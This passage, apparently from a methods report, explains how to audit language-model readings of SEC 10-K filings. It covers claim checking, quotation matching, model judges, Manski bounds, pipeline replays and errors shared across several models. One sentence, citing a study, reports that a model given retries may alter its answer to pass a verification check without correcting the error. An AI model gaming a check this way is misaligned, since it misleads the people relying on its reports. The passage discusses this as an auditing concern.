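Investors can use changes in a company's risk disclosures to find new risks, but those may not be the most serious ones. If one customer has provided 60% of a company's revenue for ten years, the company may repeat the same paragraph about that customer every year.

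### Ranking risks from the text alone

Whether a company mentions a risk at all is an even weaker indicator of severity. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that the share of companies mentioning AI in their risk sections rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. In the latest filings, 26% of all companies mentioned AI in their risk sections but not in the description of their business. The law firm O'Melveny's *2025 Risk Factor Hot Topics* (2025) found AI risks in 86% of large companies' 10-Ks filed in 2025 and tariff risks in 85%. A risk that nearly every company lists hardly distinguishes one company from another. A separate risk factor may be more informative. Kingsley and colleagues found that over 60% of S&P 500 companies mentioned AI risks in their 2024 reports, but only a little over 15% gave AI a risk factor of its own.

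Studies have paid less attention to the order in which companies list their risks. They mainly measure word counts, specific details and changes in wording, none of which tests whether companies put their most serious risks first. Nearly 60% of the companies in Kingsley and colleagues' sample used the same number of headings four years in a row. This suggests that many companies start from the previous year's layout, although they could still reorder the risks within it.

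The invented filing from the first section shows how these signals can disagree. Suppose the company describes three of its risks as follows.

| | Dominant customer | Loan covenant | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 100 | 200 | 900 |
| Names, figures and dates per 100 words | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Wording changed since last year | None | Nearly all | Some |

A model that ranked the risks by length would put the cyberattack first. Ranking them by specific detail or by changes would put the covenant first, with the customer second on detail and last on changes. None of the three signals puts the customer first. To see how grave that risk is, the model has to use what the passage says about the customer. An auditor therefore shouldn't approve a ranking because it follows the length or order of the filing, or reject one because it doesn't.

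### Risks missing from the filing

A share price's reaction to a filing cannot reveal a risk the company never disclosed. While the Google+ flaw remained secret, Alphabet's quarterly risk factors contained no new wording about it for a researcher to flag or a model to extract.

Price reactions are also hard to interpret for the risks that companies do disclose. Investors react to the whole 10-K, so a fall in the share price can't be attributed to any single risk factor. If the price doesn't move, the text may contain nothing new, or investors may have missed the new information. Baxter's share price showed little reaction to its filing, but an auditor would have been wrong to take this as proof that the new wording was unimportant.

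## Checking extracted risks against the text

An auditor can check whether a language model's reading agrees with a company's filing, because the filing is public and doesn't change. No check of the reading can reveal a risk that the company kept out of the filing. The auditor splits the reading into single claims, finds the passage behind each one, and judges whether the passage supports the claim. The auditor then searches the filing for risks that the reading missed. Software can do much of this cheaply, except for the final search.

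### Splitting a reading into claims

The checker breaks the model's reading into *atomic claims*, each of which makes one statement, because a sentence in a summary can be only partly right. For example, "One customer provides 60% of revenue and the company is close to breaching a loan covenant" makes two statements. A checker that grades the whole sentence might pass it after finding only the passage about the customer.

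*ProvenanceTrace* (Saxena, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) describes a system that checks a language model's claims against their source text. The model drafts the claims, and a second pass compares each one with the sentence it came from. The system then picks out names and keywords, retrieves source passages that contain them, and ranks the passages by how closely they resemble the claim in wording and meaning. A model judges whether the top passages support the claim. Claims with figures face a stricter test, in which the value, unit and scale must all match.

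The judge also needs a definition of support. *When Self-Verification Hurts* (2026), a study of how models check and repair answers to financial questions, gives its judge a useful one. An answer fails if it attaches a fact to the wrong company, period, unit or accounting basis, or if it contradicts itself.

For risk factors, the judge must also distinguish harm that could happen from harm that already has. Gun tested two judge models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol, on short passages written for the test. Both accepted all 20 passages that described an actual effect on the company and rejected all 40 that described a possible effect or a hypothetical event. Real risk factors can mix actual and possible harm in one long sentence, so these results are probably close to a best case.

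### Precision and recall

*Precision* is the share of the risks in a reading that are in the filing. *Recall* is the share of the filing's risks that the reading includes. Summaries A and B of the invented filing each list six risks, five of which are among the filing's ten.

| | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 5/6 = 83% | 5/6 = 83% |
| Recall | 5/10 = 50% | 5/10 = 50% |

Researchers often combine precision and recall into a single score, F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum. Both summaries score 62.5%, although Summary A leaves out the dominant customer and the covenant. A version of recall that gives severe risks more weight would give them different scores, as the section on emphasis explains.

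The scores also depend on choices the auditor makes before counting. Suppose the covenant passage adds that a breach would put a second loan in default. An auditor who counts that as a separate risk gets a total of eleven, and recall falls to 5/11, or 45%. Or suppose the company discusses foreign currency losses in its MD&A. The currency risk is an injection if the auditor compares the summary only with Item 1A, but precision rises to 6/6 if the auditor compares it with the whole 10-K.

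### What a matching quotation proves

The easiest way to find the passage behind a claim is to have the model quote it, then have software search the filing for the quotation. *Grounded Event Extraction from SEC 8-K Filings with a Fine-Grained Taxonomy* (2026) uses this method on 8-Ks, the reports that companies file when something important happens between their regular reports. Its system allows for small differences in spacing and punctuation, but discards any event whose quotation does not appear in the filing.

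In the gTrex study, which Gun wrote with P. J. Liang and reports on in the November 2026 paper, ten models quoted passages from MD&A sections. Only 50.6% of the quotations matched the source exactly, but 95.6% matched once the researchers ignored differences in spacing, typography and capital letters. An exact search would therefore have flagged 45 of every 100 quotations as suspect even though their words were right.

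Few of the remaining failures look invented either. In one group of risk-factor quotations from Gun's own pipeline, 4.8% failed both the looser matching and an attempt at repair, but 86% of those still had the source's words in the right order. For example, a quotation that spans several bullet points can fail because the list markers interrupt it.

To repair a quotation, the software first cuts it to 60 words. If the result doesn't match the filing, the software keeps the longest matching clause of at least eight words. If no clause is long enough, it substitutes the most similar sentence or excerpt from the filing, as long as the word-level similarity is at least 0.65, where 1 means identical.

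A cutoff of 0.65 can let serious mistakes through. "We were not in compliance with our leverage covenant" would easily match "We were in compliance with our leverage covenant" because they differ by only one word in nine. The repair step in the gTrex study blocks substitutions that drop a negation it checks for or change a number's sign, but the repair step in Gun's pipeline has neither check.

Substitutions were rare in that pipeline, at 2.2% of quotations from one model and 4.1% from another. The clean-up as a whole altered 22.0% and 59.5% of the two models' sampled quotations, mostly by shortening or reformatting them. An auditor who sees only the stored quotations can't tell which words came from the model, so the pipeline should keep the original output too.

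### Real quotations behind wrong claims

*Show Your Work* (2026) tested whether small open models could answer questions about SEC filings and support each answer with a verbatim quotation. Requiring the quotation exposed many errors with little downside. Most of the wrong answers that still passed came from the correct line of the filing. For example, if a table gives a customer's share of revenue as 60% this year and 48% last year, a model asked for this year's figure can quote the whole line but report 48%. A stronger checker would also require the model to quote the column heading and units. *Show Your Work* also advises caution about retries, because a model given another attempt may change its answer to pass the check without correcting the error.

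A record can have the wrong label even when its quotation supports the reported event. Gun used a model to check 150 records of economic shocks that the pipeline had accepted from risk sections. Weighted estimates from these checks indicate that 99% of the quotations supported the reported event, but only 61% of the records had the right label.

The 8-K system deals with this by sending each quotation to a separate step, which rates from 1 to 5 how well the quotation alone establishes the event and fits the category. The rating can't use the rest of the filing, so surrounding text can't raise a weak quotation's score. But some quotations are ambiguous without that text. For example, "It has defaulted on its loan" may describe the company or one of its suppliers, depending on the sentence before.

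*Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) proposes another test, in which the model sees only the passage it cited and answers the original question again. If the answer changes, the passage was not enough to produce the original answer. Roughly half of the passages that models cited failed this test. A pass proves less than a failure, because a model that misreads a clause once may misread it the same way again.

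Many systems give a page number instead of a quotation. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) scores both page-level and word-level evidence on business documents. To earn credit for word-level evidence, a system must return the correct value and draw a box around it on the page. The overlap between this box and the correct one must be at least half of the total area they cover. Page-level evidence is much easier to supply. The general commercial models and coding agents in the benchmark don't return word-level boxes, so anyone who needs them has to use a specialized extraction service. A page number helps a reviewer less than a box does, because the reviewer still has to find the passage on the page. Based on Kingsley and Jaconi's averages, one page of a risk section contains about two risk factors.

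Wrong page citations tend to be close to the right page. In *AtomCite* (2026), a study of citations in multi-page documents, 65.5% of misplaced citations were within one page of the right place and 92.5% were within five. A reviewer who finds nothing on the cited page should check nearby pages before calling the claim an injection. Automatic correction works better with a narrow search. When *AtomCite* widened its search from one page on either side to five, the precision of its corrections fell from 91.8% to 86.9%, because more pages looked plausible.

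### Error rates in long financial documents

Saxena and colleagues ran their claim checker on a financial workflow in which eight AI agents gather market information and produce investment advice. The checker found no support for 12.6% of 23,093 claims. In a second test, on general questions with Wikipedia as the source, it found no support for 30.4% of claims.

The reported hallucination rates also include search failures, so some "hallucinations" may be true statements whose evidence the system failed to find. In the financial test, the top five search results included a supporting source 91.3% of the time, compared with 72.7% in the Wikipedia test. The search therefore failed to find one in about 9% and 27% of cases, not far below the two hallucination rates.

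The financial figure could also be too low because the evidence included the agents' own logs. If one agent misread a filing and another repeated the mistake, the log could count as support. An auditor of risk readings should accept only the filing as evidence. Saxena and colleagues used a model to judge support and have not yet calibrated it against human judgments.

Models can also fail on long documents. Zhang and colleagues found that commercial models often cut long lists short, even when they read the individual entries correctly. The accuracy of Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 87.9% on documents of up to 10 pages to 27.9% on those of more than 50. The best system, which the researchers' own company makes, stayed above 94% at both lengths. Their documents are mostly forms, tables and lists, so the percentages don't apply to the prose of a risk section. But a model that stops early in a list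 of fund holdings could also stop early in a list of 32 risks.

Grieser, Cookson, Fathollahi and Venugopal examine how omission and injection affect risk summaries in "LLMs and Systematic Measurement Error" (revised July 2026). According to LeCompte, in *Distortion/Bias in LLM Summaries of Text*, they used GPT-4o-mini, Grok-3-mini, Phi-4 and Llama-3.3-70B to summarize the risk sections and quarterly earnings calls of S&P 500 companies from 2005 to 2024. All four models are old by late 2026, so an auditor would have to measure the error rates again for a current one.

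The word "systematic" in their title is important because risks dropped at random would blur a comparison between companies without favouring any of them. If a model tended to drop whatever came late in a long section, companies with long filings would look safer than they are, and a larger sample would not correct the error. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (Boustanifar and Mansouri, 2026) distinguishes this problem from the one it studies, in which two models both preserve the information in a text but can still turn it into different scores.

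### A pipeline that found 10,688 risks

Dolphin and colleagues ran the pipeline from the first section on the 2024 10-Ks of S&P 500 companies. It matched 16,615 extracted risks to categories, and the judge model graded 10,688 of those matches 4 or 5. The pipeline discarded the other 5,927, or 36%. (The paper gives 10,688 as its number of extracted risk factors, so that total seems to precede the step that keeps only one match per category.)

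A low grade means that the quotation fits its category badly, but the risk can still be real and the quotation accurate. The category for drug and medical device approvals had 179 low-graded matches. An AI agent that reviewed them attributed 30% to geography. The category's description mentioned the US regulator, the FDA, so the judge gave low grades to warnings about European or British approvals. A real risk was then missing from the output because of the category's wording, unless another passage from the same company passed. The agent rewrote the description, which roughly doubled the gap in similarity scores between examples that belonged in the category and examples that didn't. This improved the category, but it doesn't measure how many risks the pipeline now finds.

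To validate the output, Dolphin and colleagues tested whether companies in the same industry had similar risks. They represented each company as a row of ones and zeros showing which risk categories it had, and gave rare categories more weight. A category shared by half of the companies gets a weight of about 0.7, while one shared by only two gets about 5.5. They then scored the similarity of every pair of companies from 0 to 1. Pairs in the same broad industry averaged 0.254, and other pairs averaged 0.156. A random same-industry pair is more similar than a random pair from different industries 73% of the time, or 82% with narrower definitions of industry.

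The pipeline isn't given industry codes, so this is good evidence that its categories carry information about the companies. It is weak evidence about any single tag and almost no evidence about recall. A pipeline that missed data breaches at every company would pass just as well, because a risk recorded for no company can't distinguish one company from another. A pipeline that missed half of each company's risks at random might still find more overlap within industries than between them.

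The figures for banks suggest that the pipeline did miss some risks. Of the 12 banks in the sample, 83% had a tag for interest rate risk, compared with 22% of all companies. Dolphin and colleagues present this contrast as a success, and it is one as a comparison between industries. But two of the 12 banks had no such tag, and six had none for credit risk, the risk that borrowers won't repay. It is hard to believe that six large banks failed to mention credit risk, so the pipeline may have put their warnings in a neighbouring category or discarded them as poor matches. Someone would have to read the six filings to find out.

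### Model judges and human readers

Nearly all of these checks rely on a language model at some point, so an auditor needs to know how often the checking model is right. In a small direct comparison from the gTrex study, two outside readers independently judged a random sample of 100 of the 805 quotations that the study's repair had replaced with text from the source. They agreed that 74 replacements kept the meaning of the old text, 7 changed it and 2 were unclear, and they disagreed about the other 17.

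Gun and Liang gave two models the same instructions and the same 100 replacements. Gun reports that the models chose the same label on 86, slightly more often than the two readers did. But on six of those 86, both readers had chosen a different label, and on five of the six they had reached the opposite conclusion about whether the meaning had changed. The readers agreed on a changed meaning in only seven cases in the whole sample, so five such errors are not negligible. An auditor who asked a person to review only the cases where the models disagreed would have missed these errors.

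Models do better on obvious errors. The two judges in Gun's main study rejected all 90 records in which Gun had planted a defect. However, the judges differ in strictness. Gun had both judges read afresh 60 records that the first judge had already accepted twice. The first accepted 57 of them and the second accepted 42. Selecting the records this way favours the first judge, but the gap is large enough that a precision figure from one model judge partly depends on which judge is used.

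Asking a model to rate its confidence doesn't solve the problem. Boustanifar and Mansouri had seven models score earnings calls and rate their confidence in each score. Pairs of models agreed no more often when both reported high confidence.

### Why a missing risk is harder to find

A risk the model invented appears in its summary, so an auditor knows what to look for in the filing. To test the foreign currency claim in Summary A, the auditor can search for "currency" and "exchange rate" and read the passages that turn up. Summary A contains nothing that would prompt a search for the loan covenant, so the auditor can find that omission only by reading through the filing.

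Checks for omissions work best against a list, written in advance, of what should be there. *When Self-Verification Hurts* tests each answer against a set of requirements, so the judge can see which one an answer fails to meet. Since Item 105 names no required topics, an auditor of risk readings has to build such a list from each filing. Model judges seem to need one because they are poor at noticing what is missing, a weakness that *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written medical notes, calls "omission blindness". The researchers also repaired 98 notes written by clinicians, using the transcript of each consultation and an audited fact sheet, but 17 still failed the strictest checks.

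A risk may also be lost before the model reads anything. In *FinVeriQA* (2026), software splits each 10-K into its Items by looking for the headings, which appear once in the table of contents and again in the body. The first version returned 40 characters for NVIDIA's Item 1A, and a corrected version returned 114,916. Any quotation from the 40 characters would have matched the filing, so checking quotations would not have revealed the missing text. Gun's splitter labeled MD&A text as Item 1A in at least 75 of 11,127 sections. A checker that works from the same extracted text will miss the same text, so the auditor has to go back to the filing as the SEC published it.

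Comparing several models can partly substitute for a full reading. Gun took 70 records of named economic events that a judge had accepted and counted how often each model had found the events recorded by other models. The weakest model found 48% of them and the strongest found 87%. These figures leave out events that all four models missed, a shared error that the next section examines. Zhang and colleagues have the same problem with their answer key, because if every system in their pool finds nothing for a field in a real document, "nothing" becomes the proposed correct answer.

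Gun also had a model search 40 risk sections in which none of the four extraction models had found a current or past shock, and it found none either. To test whether it would have noticed one, Gun planted passages from other filings in 18 of the sections. Seventeen of the passages met the definition of a shock, and both this model and a second one found all 17. Some didn't fit the surrounding text, which may have made them easier to spot. The result is encouraging for narrow questions, where the searcher knows what to look for. Even for those questions, finding no omissions in 40 sections is statistically compatible with omissions in up to 9% of such sections.

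The auditor needs a validation sample to answer broader questions, such as whether a reading covers the company's risks. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025) argue in *Large Language Models* that researchers cannot assess the errors in a model's output without one. The sample can be small, but it has to cover the parts of each filing that no reading mentions.

Without this work, a firm that sells readings has an incentive to drop every claim that might fail a check. This can raise its precision, but it also omits any genuine risks among those claims. If a summary of the invented filing mentioned only an economic downturn, it would have 100% precision and 10% recall.

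## Replaying stored readings of real filings

Software usually processes a model's answers before an investor or researcher sees them. It selects the text the model reads, rejects answers that fail a check, and counts only some labels. An auditor could measure the effect of one of these rules by changing it and running the model again, but the model might also answer differently the second time. In a *replay*, the auditor applies the changed rule to the model's stored answers instead, so any change in the result comes from the rule.

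Gun used this design in two papers from November 2026, both based on the sample of 15,600 10-Ks. *From Prompt to Variable* concerns economic shocks, and *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (Gun, 2026) concerns debt covenants. Four mid-sized open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, read the filings: two sizes of Google's Gemma 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super. Their error rates are weak evidence about the strongest commercial models, but a stronger model's answers would still have to pass through the same kind of software.

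### When a few bad quotations sink a whole answer

In the shock study, each model returns three lists for every section it reads: risk factors, current or past shocks, and expected future shocks. The original pipeline accepted all three lists or none. One model's answer on the chip maker Skyworks Solutions contained 32 risk-factor quotations, four of which failed the matching check because they were split across bullet points. The pipeline rejected the whole answer, including a current or past shock that had passed its checks.

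Under this joint rule, each model lost less than 12% of the 12,398 available Item 1A sections. But the models failed on different filings, so only 77.6% of the sections had accepted answers from all four. Gun then replayed the answers and accepted or rejected each list separately. This raised the share accepted from all four models to 98.6% for current and past shocks, but only to 77.8% for risk factors, because the risk factor lists contained most of the failed quotations. A pipeline that extracts only risks would gain more from a better matching check than from judging each list separately.

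The joint rule rejected longer sections and older filings more often. Excluding placeholders, it kept about 92% of sections shorter than 10,000 characters but only about three-quarters of longer ones. It kept 48% of the sections filed in 2000 and 85% of those filed in 2025. A researcher who treated every rejected answer as "no shock" would find shocks becoming more common over time, partly because the pipeline rejected a smaller share of answers in later years.

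### How much the missing answers could matter

A rejected answer is missing information. The economist Charles Manski developed a simple way to handle missing information without guessing, which *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) traces to his work in 1989. The researcher calculates the result twice, first as if every missing answer were "no" and then as if every one were "yes". The true figure must lie between these two results, which are called *Manski bounds*.

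Suppose a pipeline reads 100 filings. Under the joint rule, it accepts 80 answers, 60 of which report a shock. Separate acceptance recovers 18 of the other 20, and 12 of those report a shock.

| | Accepted | Reporting a shock | Missing | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint acceptance | 80 | 60 | 20 | 60% | 80% |
| Separate acceptance | 98 | 72 | 2 | 72% | 74% |

The gap between the bounds always equals the share of answers that are missing. Many researchers assume that the missing cases resemble the observed ones, which in this example gives 60 out of 80, or 75%. Manski argues that this assumption is rarely credible outside an ideal randomized experiment. Here it would give a slightly high figure, because even the upper bound under separate acceptance is 74%.

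Gun calculated bounds for the share of real risk sections, excluding placeholders, in which at least one model recorded a current or past shock. Under joint acceptance, the share was between 65.3% and 90.3%. Separate acceptance narrowed this range from 25.0 percentage points to 1.6, with bounds of 86.3% and 87.9%.

The common shortcut would have worked well for the whole sample, since the share among jointly accepted sections was 87.1%. It would have worked worse for filings made in 2009, most of which cover the financial crisis year of 2008. For those, the share was 79.5% among jointly accepted sections and 83.5% after separate acceptance added the others.

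These bounds apply to what the models recorded, whether or not the records are correct. They also depend on which answers the pipeline stored. When an answer failed, the pipeline reran the model, up to 15 attempts in all, and kept only the latest answer. A retry could have replaced a good list of shocks, so the replay can't show exactly what a pipeline designed for separate acceptance would have collected.

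### What counts as a shock, and where to look for one

The next replay kept the joint acceptance rule but changed which sections of the 10-K count and whether the residual label for unnamed shocks counts alongside the 42 named events. It used the 8,987 filings for which all four models had completed the business description, the risk factors and the MD&A. The smaller Gemma model's results changed the most.

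| Sections counted | Labels counted | Filings with a current or past shock | Difference in debt distress (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1A | Named events | 33.7% | −2.96 |
| Items 1, 1A and 7 | Named events | 45.6% | −2.06 |
| Item 1A | Named events and residual | 69.0% | +0.02 |
| Items 1, 1A and 7 | Named events and residual | 89.4% | +5.28 |

The regression coefficient in the last column measures how much more often filings with a recorded shock also show signs of debt distress, such as a covenant breach or a lender's waiver, after allowing for year, industry and the length of Item 1A. Companies with a shock looked less distressed than others under the narrowest rules and more distressed under the broadest, although the model's answers were the same throughout.

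Part of the reversal seems to come from the residual label. It should cover events that affect the whole economy or a whole sector, but the models also used it for companies' own troubles. Two judge models each rejected 17 of 68 residual records from the smaller Gemma for this reason, compared with at most 2 of 54 named ones. If a company's own losses count as a "shock", companies with shocks will naturally be in distress more often.

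Gun tested this by dropping residual records that mentioned terms such as losses, liquidity or bankruptcy. When Gun also removed placeholders and added further controls for section length, the change in the coefficient fell from 8.2 points to 3.1, too small to distinguish from chance. In the main comparison, the sign reversed for all four models, but the change was statistically detectable for only two.

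Similar totals can also come from different lists of companies. For the larger Gemma, reading the extra sections added almost the same number of filings whether the label rule counted only named events or the residual label too, but only a third of the filings added under either rule were added under both. For example, Unified Western Grocers discusses compliance with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in its risk factors, where the model recorded only a residual shock. The MD&A reports a related expense of $1.3 million, and there the model recorded the Act as a named event. Reading the MD&A therefore adds the company only when the rule is limited to named events, because otherwise the residual label has already put it on the list.

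The problem extends beyond company filings. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science studies with 18 models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even the strongest models they tested, which are now old, led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time. By choosing among the models and a handful of prompts, a researcher could have produced a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses where there was no real effect. An auditor should therefore check whether the analyst chose the processing rules before or after seeing the results.

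### How many recorded shocks hold up

To check the records, Gun had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol judge 700 of them without telling them which rule had admitted each one. A record was strictly valid if the quotation supported the event, the event affected the economy or a whole sector, the label fit, and the company had already felt an effect. Between 25% and 44% of records met all four conditions, depending on the judge and the group of records. Without the last condition, the share was about 60% to 65%.

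The audit was stricter than the instructions given to the extraction models, but the stricter standard explains only a small part of the failures. An estimated 45% of the audited records were correct under the original instructions, compared with 36% under the audit's standard. No human coders checked the judges' verdicts on these records.

The results for whole sections are better, because a section can contain a valid shock as well as invalid ones. In 40 sections where at least one model had recorded a current or past shock, a judge found a valid one in 25. If that rate held for all such sections, about 54% of all sections would contain a valid shock, far below the Manski bounds of 86.3% to 87.9%. The sample is too small for a firm estimate, but it shows that narrow bounds can still be far from the truth.

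Neither judge's ratings showed a clear drop in validity among the records that separate acceptance recovered, although the sample can't rule out a ten-point drop. In every group, records with the residual label had lower validity than those with named labels. Among the records added from the business description and MD&A, for example, the first judge accepted 58% of those with named labels and 24% of those with the residual label.

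Missed shocks seem to be less of a problem than false ones, at least when all four models find nothing. A judge searched 40 such sections and found no missed shock, so the 95% upper limit on the share of these sections with one is 9%. Both judges also found all 17 qualifying passages that Gun had planted. The second judge flagged six of the 22 sections without a planted passage, all under the residual label, but five of those six describe standing conditions or proposed rules, which the definition excludes. Four empty answers are therefore good evidence that a section contains no named event, but weaker evidence that it contains nothing in the residual category.

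### Why a shared error cancels out

The covenant study examines whether agreement between models is good evidence that they are right. Four models judged whether a filing states a numerical covenant threshold, such as a maximum leverage ratio of 4.00 to 1. All four read only the passages that keyword rules had selected, about 12% of the text in a typical document. Gun compares them to four witnesses who watched an event through the same window and may agree because none of them could see what it hid.

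The mathematics is short. Suppose two models, A and B, extract a dollar amount from the same filing. Each output is the correct amount plus an error that both models share and an error of the model's own:

- Output A = correct amount + shared error + A's own error
- Output B = correct amount + shared error + B's own error
- Output A − output B = A's own error − B's own error

Subtracting B's output from A's cancels both the correct amount and the error the models share. Suppose the correct amount is $50 million, but both models read the wrong column, where the figure is $10 million higher. A then adds $1 million by mistake, and B omits $2 million. Their outputs are $61 million and $58 million, a difference of $3 million. If both had read the right column, their outputs would have been $51 million and $48 million, with the same difference.

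When answers are yes or no, an error by only one model makes the two models disagree, and a reviewer can investigate. If a shared error reverses both answers, the models still agree. For example, a company may state its only covenant threshold in a loan agreement attached to the 10-K as an exhibit. If the pipeline ignores exhibits, every model wrongly answers "no".

### Counting the exhibits

Gun tested this case by replaying the stored answers with and without those from debt exhibits. When only the body of the 10-K counted, each model found a threshold in about 20% to 22% of filings. Counting the exhibits raised each model's rate by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points, but the share of filings on which any two models disagreed changed by between −0.04 and +0.30 points.

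The largest change in disagreement was between the smaller Gemma and Nemotron. In 384 filings, both models switched from "no" to "yes", which did not affect their disagreement. In another 102, only one model switched and the other stayed at "no", which created a disagreement. In 54, one model switched to match the other's existing "yes", which removed a disagreement. The net result was 48 more disagreements among 15,600 filings, even though each model gained more than 440 "yes" answers.

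Cohen's kappa rose for every pair of models, while Gwet's AC1 fell for every pair. Both are standard measures of agreement adjusted for chance, but they moved in opposite directions because their formulas respond differently when "yes" answers become more common, so neither change shows whether the answers became more accurate.

Counting exhibits also changed a finding that a researcher might well publish. Between 2000–2006 and 2020–2025, the share of filings with a threshold rose by about 13 percentage points when only the body of the 10-K was counted, but by less than 8 points when exhibits were included. In the early years, a larger share of the thresholds appeared in exhibits. The models agreed about the trend with or without exhibits, so their agreement could not show which version was right.

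Some rules affect agreement. The pipeline also excluded any threshold that a model had tagged as belonging to something other than debt, such as a bank's regulatory capital requirement. The models often assigned these tags differently, and when Gun removed the exclusion, disagreement fell by 1.7 to 2.9 points. But the rule had also hidden some shared errors. In 56 filings, removing it changed all four models' answers from "no" to "yes", and a full reading found a genuine debt threshold in every one.

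### Reading filings that all four models marked "no"

Comparing the models' outputs can't reveal an error they all share, so someone has to read the filings. Gun used two frontier models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, to read 420 filings in full, including the debt exhibits. All four extraction models had marked 220 of these filings "no", but the frontier models found a threshold in 16 of those 220.

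| Filings marked "no" by all four models | In the sample | Read in full | With a threshold | Implied misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No passages selected | 739 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Debt exhibit attached | 833 | 60 | 11 | 153 |
| No debt exhibit attached | 9,458 | 120 | 5 | 394 |
| Total | 11,030 | 220 | 16 | 547 |

Sixteen out of 220 is 7.3%, but this overstates the miss rate because the readings covered a larger share of the filings with exhibits than of those without. Scaling up each row separately gives 547 misses among 11,030 filings, or 5.0%. Gun estimates the *false omission rate*, the share of "no" answers that should have been "yes", at 5.2%, with a 95% interval from 2.5% to 9.2%. That estimate weights the filings to represent the wider population of 10-Ks and includes 50 misses found while testing the exclusion for non-debt thresholds.

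In the same readings, all four models missed the stated threshold in about 3.7% of all filings. About 31% of all filings state a threshold, so all four models miss about 12% of the filings they should find, and no single model's recall can exceed about 88%.

All 16 misses in the table came from rules that applied to every model:

- In eight, the prompt did not ask for that kind of clause, such as the level at which a dormant covenant takes effect.
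- In five, the keyword rules had not selected the passage.
- In two, the filing gave the threshold as a formula, and the pipeline counted only numbers.
- In one, all four models had extracted the threshold, but the sentence ran across a page break and their quotations failed the matching check.

A better model given the same passages, prompt and checks would probably have missed most of these too. The false omission rate also depends on what the researcher wants to count, and it falls to about 1% if only ordinary tests that a borrower must meet at regular intervals qualify.

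Lawyers encountered a similar problem when they began using keywords to search documents for lawsuits. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) describes a 1985 experiment in which lawyers and paralegals searched until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but they had found about 20%. The paper also shows how losses compound across steps. If keyword rules select 85% of the relevant passages and a model recognizes 85% of those, overall recall is 72%.

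A reviewer who checked only the filings on which the four models disagreed would accept the models' answers on about 89% of all filings without reading them. The disagreements are still worth checking, since the full readings found a threshold in 48 of 60. They also found one in 138 of the 140 sampled filings with unanimous "yes" answers. The main risk is in the unanimous "no" answers, which have no quotation to check. A standard statistical method that infers the truth from the pattern of the models' answers gave the chance of a miss in such a filing as less than 1 in 10,000, but the estimate from the full readings was about 1 in 20.

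### Whether a more varied panel would help

An auditor who uses models from different companies may still encounter shared errors, because models also make similar mistakes for reasons unrelated to any pipeline. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with one-third for random guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

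Adding more models therefore adds less evidence than the same number of independent models would. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine model judges provided about as much information as 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Asking a single model the same question repeatedly is no safer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that when GPT-4.1, now an old model, gave the same answer to a hard science question at least 80% of the time, that answer was wrong in 48% of cases.

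Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models both accept the same false claim. The rate depends on each model's error rate and on the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if two equally accurate models always err together. For two models with the same error rate *p* and a correlation of *r*, it is:

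*p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

One method reads a model's internal signals instead of its written answers. With this method, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. If both models accept 10% of false claims, this would reduce the rate of shared errors from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving both models' error rates while leaving the correlation at 0.36 would reduce it to 2.0%. The rate measured in the experiment was 9.8% for pairs from the same family and 8.9% for pairs from different families. An auditor choosing a second model should therefore care more about its accuracy than about who made it.

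Gorbett and colleagues also propose a check that needs no correct answers. Each model separately judges a claim and its opposite, for instance that one number is larger than another and that it is smaller. If two models accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true. An auditor could do the same with "the company has breached its covenant" and "the company has not breached its covenant". The check fails when both models consistently choose the wrong claim, because neither model contradicts itself.

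Disagreement between models is more informative, because it gives an auditor reason to think that at least some of the scores are unreliable. Boustanifar and Mansouri found an average rank correlation of only 0.52 between models that scored the same earnings calls, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation was 0.85 for sentiment but 0.23 for a measure that only required counting specific words and dividing by the length of the text. For some measures, a regression coefficient changed sign depending on the model. Newer models disagreed less, but still substantially.

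### From covenants to risk factors

Shared errors cancel out whenever an auditor compares readings, including lists of risks. The 5% and 88% figures apply only to covenant thresholds in one pipeline, with each model run once. Risk factors have less definite boundaries than covenant thresholds, which are narrow facts that a reader can point to in the text. A shared instruction such as "list the ten main risks" would also make every model leave some risks out. Shared omissions could therefore be more common in risk summaries than in the covenant study, but neither of Gun's papers measures them.

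The full readings could also be wrong. The two readers agreed about 410 of the 420 filings, but both are models and could make the same mistake. If both overlooked a threshold that the four extraction models had also missed, the 5% estimate is too low. As a partial check, Gun labelled 40 clauses without seeing the readers' answers. Thirty had a settled answer, which Gun matched on 24, differed from on two and left undecided on four. If a specialist can't settle every covenant clause, human readers of risk factors will need clear rules and a way to resolve disputes.

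An auditor of risk readings could use the same design by storing the models' answers, replaying them under different rules, and having people read a random sample of the filings on which the models agree. The human reading would take the most work. In the shock study, finding no misses in 40 sections left a 95% upper limit of 9% on the miss rate. Lowering that limit to 1% would require reading nearly 400 sections without finding a miss.

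## Experiments on what a reading emphasises

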